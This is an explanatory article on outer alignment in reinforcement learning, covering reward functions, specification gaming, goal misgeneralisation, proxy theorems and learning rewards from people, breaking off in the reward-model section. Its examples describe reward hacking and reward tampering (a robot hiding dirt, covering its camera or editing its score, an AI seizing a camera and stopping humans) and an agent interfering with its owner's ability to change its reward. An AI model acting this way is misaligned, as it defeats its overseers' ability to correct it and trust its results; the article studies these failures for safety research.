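# The Outer Alignment Problem: Why Human Values Are Hard to Specify for Reinforcement Learners

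## What is the outer alignment problem?

The outer alignment problem is the problem of giving a machine-learning system a training objective that captures what its designers want. It arises because engineers shape the behaviour of a modern AI system indirectly, by writing an objective that scores what the system does and a learning algorithm that adjusts the system to improve its scores. If the objective leaves out something the designers care about, the scores can go up while the behaviour gets worse. A companion problem, inner alignment, is whether the trained system pursues the objective or some other aim that happened to score well during training.

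*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". Researchers have since redefined them several times, and they disagree about whether the outer alignment problem needs to be solved. Much of that disagreement is about how reward mechanically affects a learning system.

### Reinforcement learning

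Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent acts again. For example, the agent might be a household robot whose makers want it to keep floors clean. At each moment the robot gets an observation, such as a camera image, and a learned rule called its policy turns that observation into an action, such as driving forward or lowering a brush. Here the policy is a neural network, in effect a very large formula, and training consists of adjusting the numbers in it, called weights or parameters.

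The reward function assigns a number to what the robot does, for example +1 if the floor is clean when the robot stops and 0 otherwise. Whatever computes that number is called the grader. It can be a program, a test suite, a person or another model.

Training usually proceeds in episodes, stretches of activity with a beginning and an end. For the robot, an episode might be one cleaning session. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another example, a conversation with a chatbot, where the length depends on what both sides do. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so a slower robot gets a slightly lower return.

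Murphy gives the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This is a good description of what the training algorithm selects for, but it does not establish that the trained network has that sum as its own goal.

The course of training depends on both the reward function and the situations in which developers choose to have the agent practise. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* defines a reinforcement schedule as "a pairing of world states and reinforcement events", meaning which situations the agent meets and which of its actions are rewarded there. The order matters too, since what an agent learns early affects what it tries later. Two robots with the same reward function could have very different schedules if one practises in empty show flats and the other among toys, pets and people.

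### How a reward changes a policy

The most direct way to turn rewards into learning is the policy gradient, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as the foundation of almost all policy optimisation algorithms. Its simplest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. The agent acts, the grader scores the result, and the algorithm changes the network's parameters by this amount:

change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

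Here θ stands for the parameters, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*, G is the return that followed, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. The update makes that action more probable in proportion to the return. If the return is negative, the action becomes less probable (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

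To work through a single step by hand, suppose the robot stands in a doorway and can either vacuum the hall or go back to its dock. The network gives each option a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Both logits start at 0, so each option has probability 0.5. The learning rate is 1, and the robot vacuums and earns a reward of +1.

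*Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the gradient for exactly this set-up. For the chosen option's logit it is 1 minus that option's probability, here +0.5. For the other option's logit it is minus that option's probability, here −0.5. Multiplying by a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1 changes nothing, so the logits move to +0.5 and −0.5. The new probability of vacuuming is

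e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607) ≈ 0.73.

A reward of −1 would have lowered the probability to 0.27, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5. If the robot vacuums the hall a second time for another +1, the probability rises only to about 0.82, because the gradient shrinks as the action becomes more likely and is now 0.27.

The example treats the two logits as the only parameters. In a real network, every logit depends on many shared weights, so an update after one session in one doorway also changes what the robot does in other doorways and in rooms it has never seen. How far the change spreads depends on what the network already represents and what else it has trained on, and no engineer sets this by hand.

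In the formula, reward appears only as a multiplier on the update. The robot's network takes in a camera image and outputs an action. A separate training program then reads the reward and adjusts the weights. The update works without giving the policy any information about the reward, although engineers can feed the reward in as an extra observation, and a capable language model may infer from context how a grader will mark its answer. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, made the same point about language models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. He argued that the policy has no access to the reward by default, so training amounts to a nearly blind search for something that works.

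This also means that REINFORCE uses only the rewards for actions the agent took. If a careless engineer writes a reward function that gives a million points for setting fire to the carpet, but no robot lights a fire during training, that reward never affects the weights. Hubinger and colleagues stress that once training has ended, the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective. In a customer's kitchen, the robot's behavior depends on its weights, and the reward function matters only through how it changed those weights during training.

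### What the terms mean

The 2019 definitions start from the worry that a trained network might itself search through possible plans and pick the one that ranks highest by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its internal standard the mesa-objective. They call the objective that the training algorithm uses the base objective. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, while inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective.

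Read strictly, this limits inner alignment to systems that search. Many things serve a purpose without searching, such as the paper's example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no search algorithm. Many writers now use the term more loosely, for any case where what a trained agent pursues might differ from its training objective, regardless of how the agent works internally.

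In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger defined outer alignment by a test instead of a gap. An objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. Roughly, a model is intent aligned if pursuing its apparent goal without mistakes would not lead it to do anything people would judge bad or dangerous. For the robot, the test is whether anybody would want one that earns the highest score the reward function allows in every home it ever enters.

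This definition is more precise than the 2019 wording, but it has two difficulties, both discussed in the comments on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. One participant objects that a model could score perfectly on any finite set of data by memorising the answers, and that such a model hardly seems intent aligned. If it is not, no objective could count as outer aligned. Another participant grants that a reward function may have no clear value over the whole world, and that outer alignment begins to break down as a concept where that happens. The second difficulty seems to me more serious in practice.

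 A function written for kitchen floors assigns no sensible number to a garden or a hospital ward.

Hubinger later redefined both terms again, and Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) quotes the new definitions. Outer alignment became the problem of finding a reward function for which a model optimising it would be desirable, and inner alignment became the problem of explaining why training would produce that model. As in 2020, the emphasis is on a hypothetical agent that takes the reward function as its goal.

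On the podcast AXRP (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" more narrowly, to describe the two steps of one strategy. Developers first find an objective that captures what humans want "well enough to be getting on with", then build a system that has internalised that objective, or at least does no optimising beyond it. Christiano doubted that anyone can look at a finished system and identify an outer part and an inner part, and he expected that the eventual solution would not divide that way.

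He still found outer alignment useful as a warm-up problem. If the reward function is good and no single decision can do much harm, developers can let the system act and correct it by training on its mistakes. This argument fails when one decision can be catastrophic, because a system that behaves well on average might still do something terrible once in a quadrillion decisions.

These accounts differ even for a simple case, such as a floor-cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing the amount of dirt a camera can see. Under the 2019 definition there is a gap, because the owner wants a clean floor and the reward measures how clean the floor looks, but the definition doesn't specify how much the gap matters. Under the stricter 2020 test, the objective fails if a perfect maximiser would hide the dirt, even though a clumsy robot might learn good habits from the same reward. On Christiano's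 account, the owner needs a trustworthy objective only if the plan is for the robot to adopt it. A developer with another plan could use the dirt count as a training signal without considering what a perfect maximiser would do.

In a 2025 essay, Hubinger changes the emphasis again, describing outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. Overseers have a ground truth to train against only if they can read a transcript and see what went wrong. In November 2025, he judged that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work.

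### How a cleaning robot can go wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong reward. If the robot sweeps crumbs under the rug, the camera can't detect them, so the robot earns +1 and the update makes rug-sweeping more likely. Visible dirt was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wanted. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called specification gaming, and MIT's *Week 2*, a course unit on outer alignment, lists it among the problem's main failure modes. A reward can also be wrong without being gamed. If the score doesn't account for harm to the cat, a robot that uses a toxic cleaning fluid may still score highly.

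Now suppose the owner fixes all this by having a careful person inspect every floor, lift the rugs and check on the cat, so that the reward is correct in every training session. But all the training homes have pale floors, on which dirt shows up as dark patches. A robot that removes dirt and a robot that removes dark patches get identical returns, so the rewards don't favour the first over the second. In a house with a black rug, the dark-patch robot may scrub the rug until it frays. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the robot learns the wrong goal and pursues it competently.

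Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a maze in which every door is red. The agent earns 1 for reaching a door, but an agent that had learned to "reach something red" would score just as well. Only a test in a maze with blue doors and stray red objects would show which goal the agent had learned. The maze was a thought experiment, but the later CoinRun experiment found the same pattern in a trained agent. Adding blue doors to the training mazes might help, without any change to the reward function, whereas grading the original mazes more carefully would not.

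In the remaining case, the robot interferes with the signal. It tapes a photograph of a spotless floor over the camera, or gains access to the computer that stores its scores and enters a +1. This is reward tampering, which means altering the process that computes or delivers the reward instead of doing the task. Christiano gives the example of an AI system that tries to make a camera show happy humans. Pursued far enough, that aim favours seizing control of the camera and stopping any humans who get in the way. In teaching slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto state the design rule that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control. This rule is easy to follow in a board game, but much harder to follow in a house where the robot can reach the camera and computer that determine its reward.

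Sweeping crumbs under the rug exploits what the grader fails to measure without changing the grader, whereas taping over the lens tampers with what the grader can detect. The distinction is not always sharp, since a robot that parks in front of the lens does a little of both. Tampering is also hard to classify as an outer or inner failure. Turner's essay distinguishes a loss function as mathematics from the physical machinery that computes it. The mathematical rule "+1 if the floor is clean" may be exactly what the owner wants, even though the machinery also gives the reward for a photograph of a clean floor. Tampering is therefore an outer failure if "the objective" means the machinery, but a failure of implementation if it means the mathematics.

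The worked update also shows two ways tampering could begin. A robot might block the camera by accident during training, earn +1, and so become more likely to block it again, without any concept of reward. This requires only a badly protected camera. Alternatively, a more capable agent might come to care about its score and work out how to raise it. Training with this update rule could produce such an agent, but it won't necessarily do so.

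Anyone who wants to train an agent with good aims has to ask whether people can specify the right objective, either by writing it down or by having a machine learn it from them, and whether they need to. The definitions that imagine a perfect maximiser of the reward seem to require this, since such an agent would find any flaw in the objective. Turner, a proponent of shard theory, denies that the reward has to express the goal. According to shard theory, rewards shape an agent's values without defining them, so he thinks developers should ask which rewards, in which situations, produce the values they want. The update rule is compatible with that view, since it uses reward only to strengthen or weaken what the agent did. But if the agent earned its +1 by sweeping crumbs under the rug, the update will strengthen that behaviour too.

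## Why can nobody write down a reward function for what people want?

The most direct way to get a trustworthy objective is to write one. For the cleaning robot, that means turning "keep the floor clean, and don't do anything I'd hate" into a rule that gives a number to everything the robot might do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes two claims about why such a rule is hard to write. The first, complexity of value, is that human values have no short description. The second, fragility of value, is that leaving one component out of the description can ruin the outcome.

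Human values could be complex without being fragile, or fragile without being complex. The Alignment Forum's entry *Complexity of value* compares fragility to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right won't connect you to someone similar to your friend. A phone number is fragile in this sense even though it is short, while an encyclopaedia is long but still useful if a page falls out.

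### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky argued that human values are complex in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. This mindless device resets time to make outcomes more likely if they score well on its user's formula. In the story, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user scores outcomes by her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which scores highly because it moves her away from the centre.

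The user can forbid explosions, but then the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Further patches require finer judgements. The user would prefer a rescue without burns or trauma, and would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger. The user could make any of these judgements if asked, but hadn't put them in the formula, and nobody can tell in advance which ones a plan will require. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

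The technical version of the claim uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. Yudkowsky grants that some finite program would reproduce every judgement a person would make, but he thinks it would be long. In support, *Complexity of value* quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. The list makes the thesis plausible but doesn't prove it, because many different-looking facts can follow from one short rule, as the orbits of the planets do. Nobody has worked out how far human judgements can be compressed.

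A wish can also be short if it refers to values instead of listing them, as in "do what I should wish for". Yudkowsky argues that this is safe only if the genie already shares the wisher's standards, in which case the genie already contains the long description.

Language models now contain something like that long description. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished a machine that understands human values from a function that people can use to tell good outcomes from bad ones. A machine's understanding alone doesn't give people such a function, since the machine might lie or stay silent. MIRI researchers had thought the function would be hard to get, largely because value is complex. Barnett argued that the language model GPT-4 was already good at telling good outcomes from bad ones, unless one demanded far better than human performance.

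In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay saying that it had always been about how complex a superintelligence's own goals would have to be, not about what it could predict or understand. Barnett's evidence doesn't refute that narrow point, since a large model's weights are themselves an enormous description. But it weakens the inference that nobody can supply a description that long, because training on human text now supplies much of it without anyone writing it down. An engineer who uses the model's judgements as a reward is learning a reward function instead of writing one, and then has to worry about outcomes that the model overrates. Complexity is also only part of the difficulty, because simple goals are hard to specify too.

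### Fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines minds that are missing just one part of human values. One lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the right feelings but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody is there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

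He claims that more than one omission is this bad, though not that all of them are. That is still a problem for designers, because they can't know how much an accidental omission matters until they notice it.

The essay contains little argument for the claim. Yudkowsky says a full defence would rely on 75% of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he states the conclusion without giving that defence. His examples also depend largely on one mind controlling the whole future and pushing its goal as far as it will go. A household robot, which would have no such control, would probably just be dull if it had all its owner's values except a taste for novelty.

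The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a related objection in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He grants that if a system optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers should build AI systems that follow instructions safely, and that this leaves more room for error. Such a system mainly needs to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown. Its sense of what to refuse could be slightly odd and inhuman, and it could still refuse in every case it actually meets. He compares it to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use.

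Carlsmith concedes that a system with even some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its scruples don't cover. So his objection narrows the fragility claim to one kind of agent, but developers still have to avoid building that kind.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a version of the fragility claim for a simple mathematical model.

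Suppose the robot's owner cares about two things, clean floors and undamaged furniture, and the robot has 100 units of time and care to divide between them. It spends *a* units on the floors and *b* on the furniture, so a + b = 100. The owner's true utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit spent on either one matters less than the one before. The reward function covers only the floors, so the proxy is ln a. The robot starts at a = 20 and shifts effort towards whatever raises the proxy.

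| Floors (a) | Furniture (b) | Proxy, ln a | True utility, ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.38 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

At first the owner gains, because the floors were too dirty. The owner starts to lose past the even split, and would have been better off without the robot past (80, 20). The step from (99, 1) to (99.99, 0.01) raises the proxy by about 0.01 and lowers the owner's true utility by 4.6. After that, the proxy can rise by only about 0.0001 more, while true utility falls without bound as *b* approaches zero. At (99, 1), a little more care for the furniture would raise true utility 99 times as much as the same amount of care for the floors, but the reward function has no term for furniture.

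Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers any number of attributes. Utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising together. The proxy also rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The robot pushes the proxy towards its highest achievable value. Under two further conditions, true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designer included.

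One condition is that for any level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, as in the logarithms above, help to satisfy this condition. If the owner's utility were a + b, the condition would fail, and moving everything from furniture to floors would leave utility at 100.

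The other condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to leave the owner worse off. If the robot could not physically push *b* below 20, it would stop at (80, 20) and the owner would be no worse off than at the start. The model also assumes that the robot can always convert a loss in an omitted attribute into a gain in the proxy. That is reasonable for time and money, but family photographs in a locked cabinet are safe if the robot cannot make the floors cleaner by sacrificing them.

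The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and it also eventually falls when any other pair of attributes is rewarded instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects such failures to principal–agent models in economics, where incentives tied to measurable results can lead people away from what their employer wants.

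### When a proxy is hackable

Leaving something out is only one way for a proxy to differ from the real objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, considered every possible difference. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂ its expected return under the proxy. In words, switching from π′ to π would improve the score and make things worse. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable, and no improvement on the proxy can ever reduce the true return.

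Their illustration is also a cleaning robot, which can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot just picks a set of rooms and cleans them, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. It sometimes scores a better set the same as a worse one, but it never scores the worse set higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

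Ignoring fine detail also has mixed results. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each is safe, since any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same rewards rank the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen.

These safe cases disappear once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on half of all days, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The proxy that ignores the kitchen gives them values of 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

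The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action times how often the policy takes it there, with later visits discounted. Each policy can therefore be represented as a point whose coordinates are these discounted counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions define different directions, then from any point with room to move on all sides, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. This is still true among policies that already score well on the proxy, because that set also has points with room on all sides. It is also true among almost deterministic policies.

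With a finite set of policies, the points have gaps between them, so one can usually turn the direction slightly, until two policies tie, without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always do, and if the true reward ranks one policy above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree completely or reverse the order.

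The finite case includes all deterministic policies in a finite environment, but it guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the designer still has to find it. It also doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which output probabilities and can vary continuously. A network with far fewer weights than there are situations can represent only a lower-dimensional subset of all policies, so the impossibility theorem may not apply to it either. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets of this kind allow a safe proxy and others don't.

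*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a proxy passes the test only if it is equivalent to the true reward, and argues that a better definition would separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the goal. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts a pair of policies even if the difference between them is tiny, or if no training run would ever find them. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable under this definition because it gives no credit for solving climate change, even though that omission doesn't matter in practice.

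### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even when a designer knows and can state what matters, the form of the reward function is sometimes an obstacle. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current situation and action (and perhaps the next situation) but not on earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines what a designer can express in this form, assuming she knows exactly what she wants.

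Abel and colleagues considered three kinds of task. The designer might name a set of acceptable policies, which should all score better than the rest. She might rank policies, for instance as great, good and to be avoided, and remain indifferent about others. Or she might rank trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions an agent goes through, as in "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty". They proved that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can express.

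One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the agent must use each action exactly once. In the household version, the robot passes through the hall and then the kitchen, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner wants it to vacuum one room and mop the other, and doesn't mind which. Vacuuming and mopping earn rewards v₁ and m₁ in the hall, and v₂ and m₂ in the kitchen. The two acceptable plans earn v₁ + m₂ and m₁ + v₂, and the two unacceptable plans earn v₁ + v₂ and m₁ + m₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable plans can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the owner picks.

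Another task that no Markov reward can express is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but must stick to it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If going left and going up are both optimal in every square, so is zigzagging between them. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

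Some of the counterexamples are less worrying than others. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that one of them depends on a preference between two policies that differ only in a situation neither ever reaches. But Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, rewards could not express some of these sets. The failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

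The vacuum-and-mop task is easy to fix by including a record of what the robot did in the hall as part of the kitchen situation. A grader that reads a whole conversation before scoring it already has such a record. Other formal languages also help in some cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time, can express a ranking of policies that Markov rewards can't, and that Markov rewards can express another ranking that linear temporal logic can't. These results are a smaller obstacle to specifying human values than the previous ones, since a designer who knows what is missing can often add it.

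Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that, for a finite environment and a fully stated task, either produces a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the designer has to know the environment to use it. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. A manufacturer who sells the same robot to thousands of households faces a version of this problem.

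### How experts write rewards in practice

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested how often competent people get rewards wrong, which the theorems don't establish. The 30 participants had all studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only at the food and only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry.

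Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer was to give a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and every algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent along the way, and 53% submitted a reward function whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts. Most of these faulty functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners. Of all submissions, 83% were valid for adjacent corners and 47% for opposite corners.

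The most common cause was a misunderstanding of how the algorithm uses rewards. In 83% of cases, participants rated how good each condition was, while the algorithm adds rewards up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. This is a defensible ranking of the conditions, but as a reward function it makes staying at the water and drinking forever the best policy, because the agent keeps collecting 0.3 without ever risking the walk to the food.

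The study also tested whether people fit their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by performance, and the rankings with a discount factor of 0.99 barely correlated with those at 0.8. So even with a correct reward function, how well the trained agent does also depends on the learning algorithm and its settings.

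One grid world and an hour's work are limited evidence about professional practice, and a team building a real product would test its agent for longer. But real products rarely have a goal that fits in one line. In the same paper's survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error for their most recent reward function.

### When optimisation is limited

The two theorems about proxies make different assumptions about how hard the agent optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that it pushes the proxy to its limit. Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path of training and ask only whether some improvement in the proxy is harmful. Neither result implies that a particular training run will go wrong. In the floors-and-furniture example, a robot that stops anywhere between a = 20 and a = 80 leaves its owner better off, even though its reward function omits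 half of what the owner wants.

Real agents search less widely than the Outcome Pump, which considers everything that physics allows. A robot trained with REINFORCE, for example, can only strengthen actions it has tried. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. To know when to stop optimizing, a developer needs a separate check on the true objective, and a more capable agent may reach the turning point sooner.

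Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways of limiting the damage. The first is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy doesn't mention. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to protect many things that they can't fully list. In the two-attribute example, the restriction would also leave the robot idle, because it can't improve the floors without taking effort from the furniture.

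The second is to keep changing the proxy. The owner would reward floor-cleaning at (20, 80), where floors matter more at the margin, then halt the robot or change its reward around (50, 50). This reliably helps only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react, and doesn't interfere with the owner's ability to change the reward. If the first condition fails, switching the robot off immediately gives the best worst-case guarantee.

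Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that developers should restrict which policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or use methods that don't maximise a reward at all, such as imitating people. They expect reward functions learned from human data to be "almost certainly hackable" too. They advise using such functions to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy itself before deploying it.

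## Can the reward be learned from people instead?

An engineer who can't write down what people want can try to infer it from what people do or from which of two results they say is better. Since 2022, several groups have measured how much an agent can optimise a learned reward before the results get worse.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. A robot might watch its owner clean for a month, work out what she seems to care about, and clean to that standard. If it only copied her, it would never clean better than she does, and it might not know what to do in a different house.

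Some of the ambiguity in this inference is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the same behaviour optimal, so it doesn't matter which version the robot learns. The robot may also learn too little from one house, since an owner without carpets never shows how she would treat them. Watching her in enough different houses would fix that, provided she always acts in the best way for her own goals.

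People don't always choose the best action, so many methods assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, the worse a mistake is, the less often people make it. The assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If the robot's owner forgets to clean behind the sofa every week, the robot will conclude that she doesn't mind the dust there.

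Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a robot could infer about a person's preferences without assuming anything about how rational she is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. The robot is given the policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

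Suppose the owner wipes the counter every evening and never mops the floor. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for wiping | Reward for mopping | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, reward R | +1 | −1 | Highest reward | Wipes | Wiping |
| Anti-rational planner, reward −R | −1 | +1 | Lowest reward | Wipes | Mopping |
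| Fixed policy, no reward | 0 | 0 | Always wipes | Wipes | Nothing in particular |

Watching her for longer can't show which of these explanations is right, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

This ignorance can lead the robot to do badly by its owner's real standard. The robot's regret is the difference in value, by that standard, between the best it could have done and what it did. If her reward function could be anything, then whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward function.

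### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Two of these explanations look perverse, and scientists usually deal with such theories by preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program. A program for the fixed-policy explanation contains the owner's policy and an instruction to follow it. Every other explanation also has to generate that policy, so none can be much shorter. The anti-rational explanation adds only two minus signs to the rational one, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

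They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the perverse ones, because it has to specify a person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to specify how much of each price was taste and how much was error. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as flipping a sign take few symbols.

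One critic replied that the same argument would undermine physics. Any history of the universe fits a theory in which the universe starts empty and a single law states that this exact history follows, yet physicists successfully use simplicity to find laws. The critic added that the sensible explanation could be complicated and still be the shortest. Perhaps the shortest way to describe the owner's behaviour is to describe her goals and how she pursues them. The fixed-policy program would then have to contain that description, which would make it slightly longer.

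The reply in the paper's defence was that physicists are trying to predict events, and a robot that knows the owner's whole policy can already predict her perfectly. Even unlimited data wouldn't let it separate her goals from her mistakes. The critic is right that nobody has proved the claim about length. But even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, it is only a couple of symbols shorter than its mirror image, and a change of programming language could reverse that. Another participant doubted that people have a reward in their heads that drives their behaviour. If they don't, there may be no single true pair to find.

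Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The robot can't learn these from observation alone. Even the weak assumption that the owner wants something and tends to act in ways that get it lets the robot discard both perverse explanations. It still won't know whether she dislikes mopping or intends to mop but always runs out of energy.

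People routinely make such judgements about each other and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a robot could use. But the judgements vary between cultures, and a person's view of their own values can change with the order of the questions they are asked. Researchers have had some success with narrower assumptions. For example, they have inferred a person's preferences together with a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future.

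### Learning a reward model from comparisons

Developers of language models usually ask people directly. They show someone two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person prefers, and train a network called a reward model to predict such choices. The standard assumption about how people choose is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write it as

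P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/β)).

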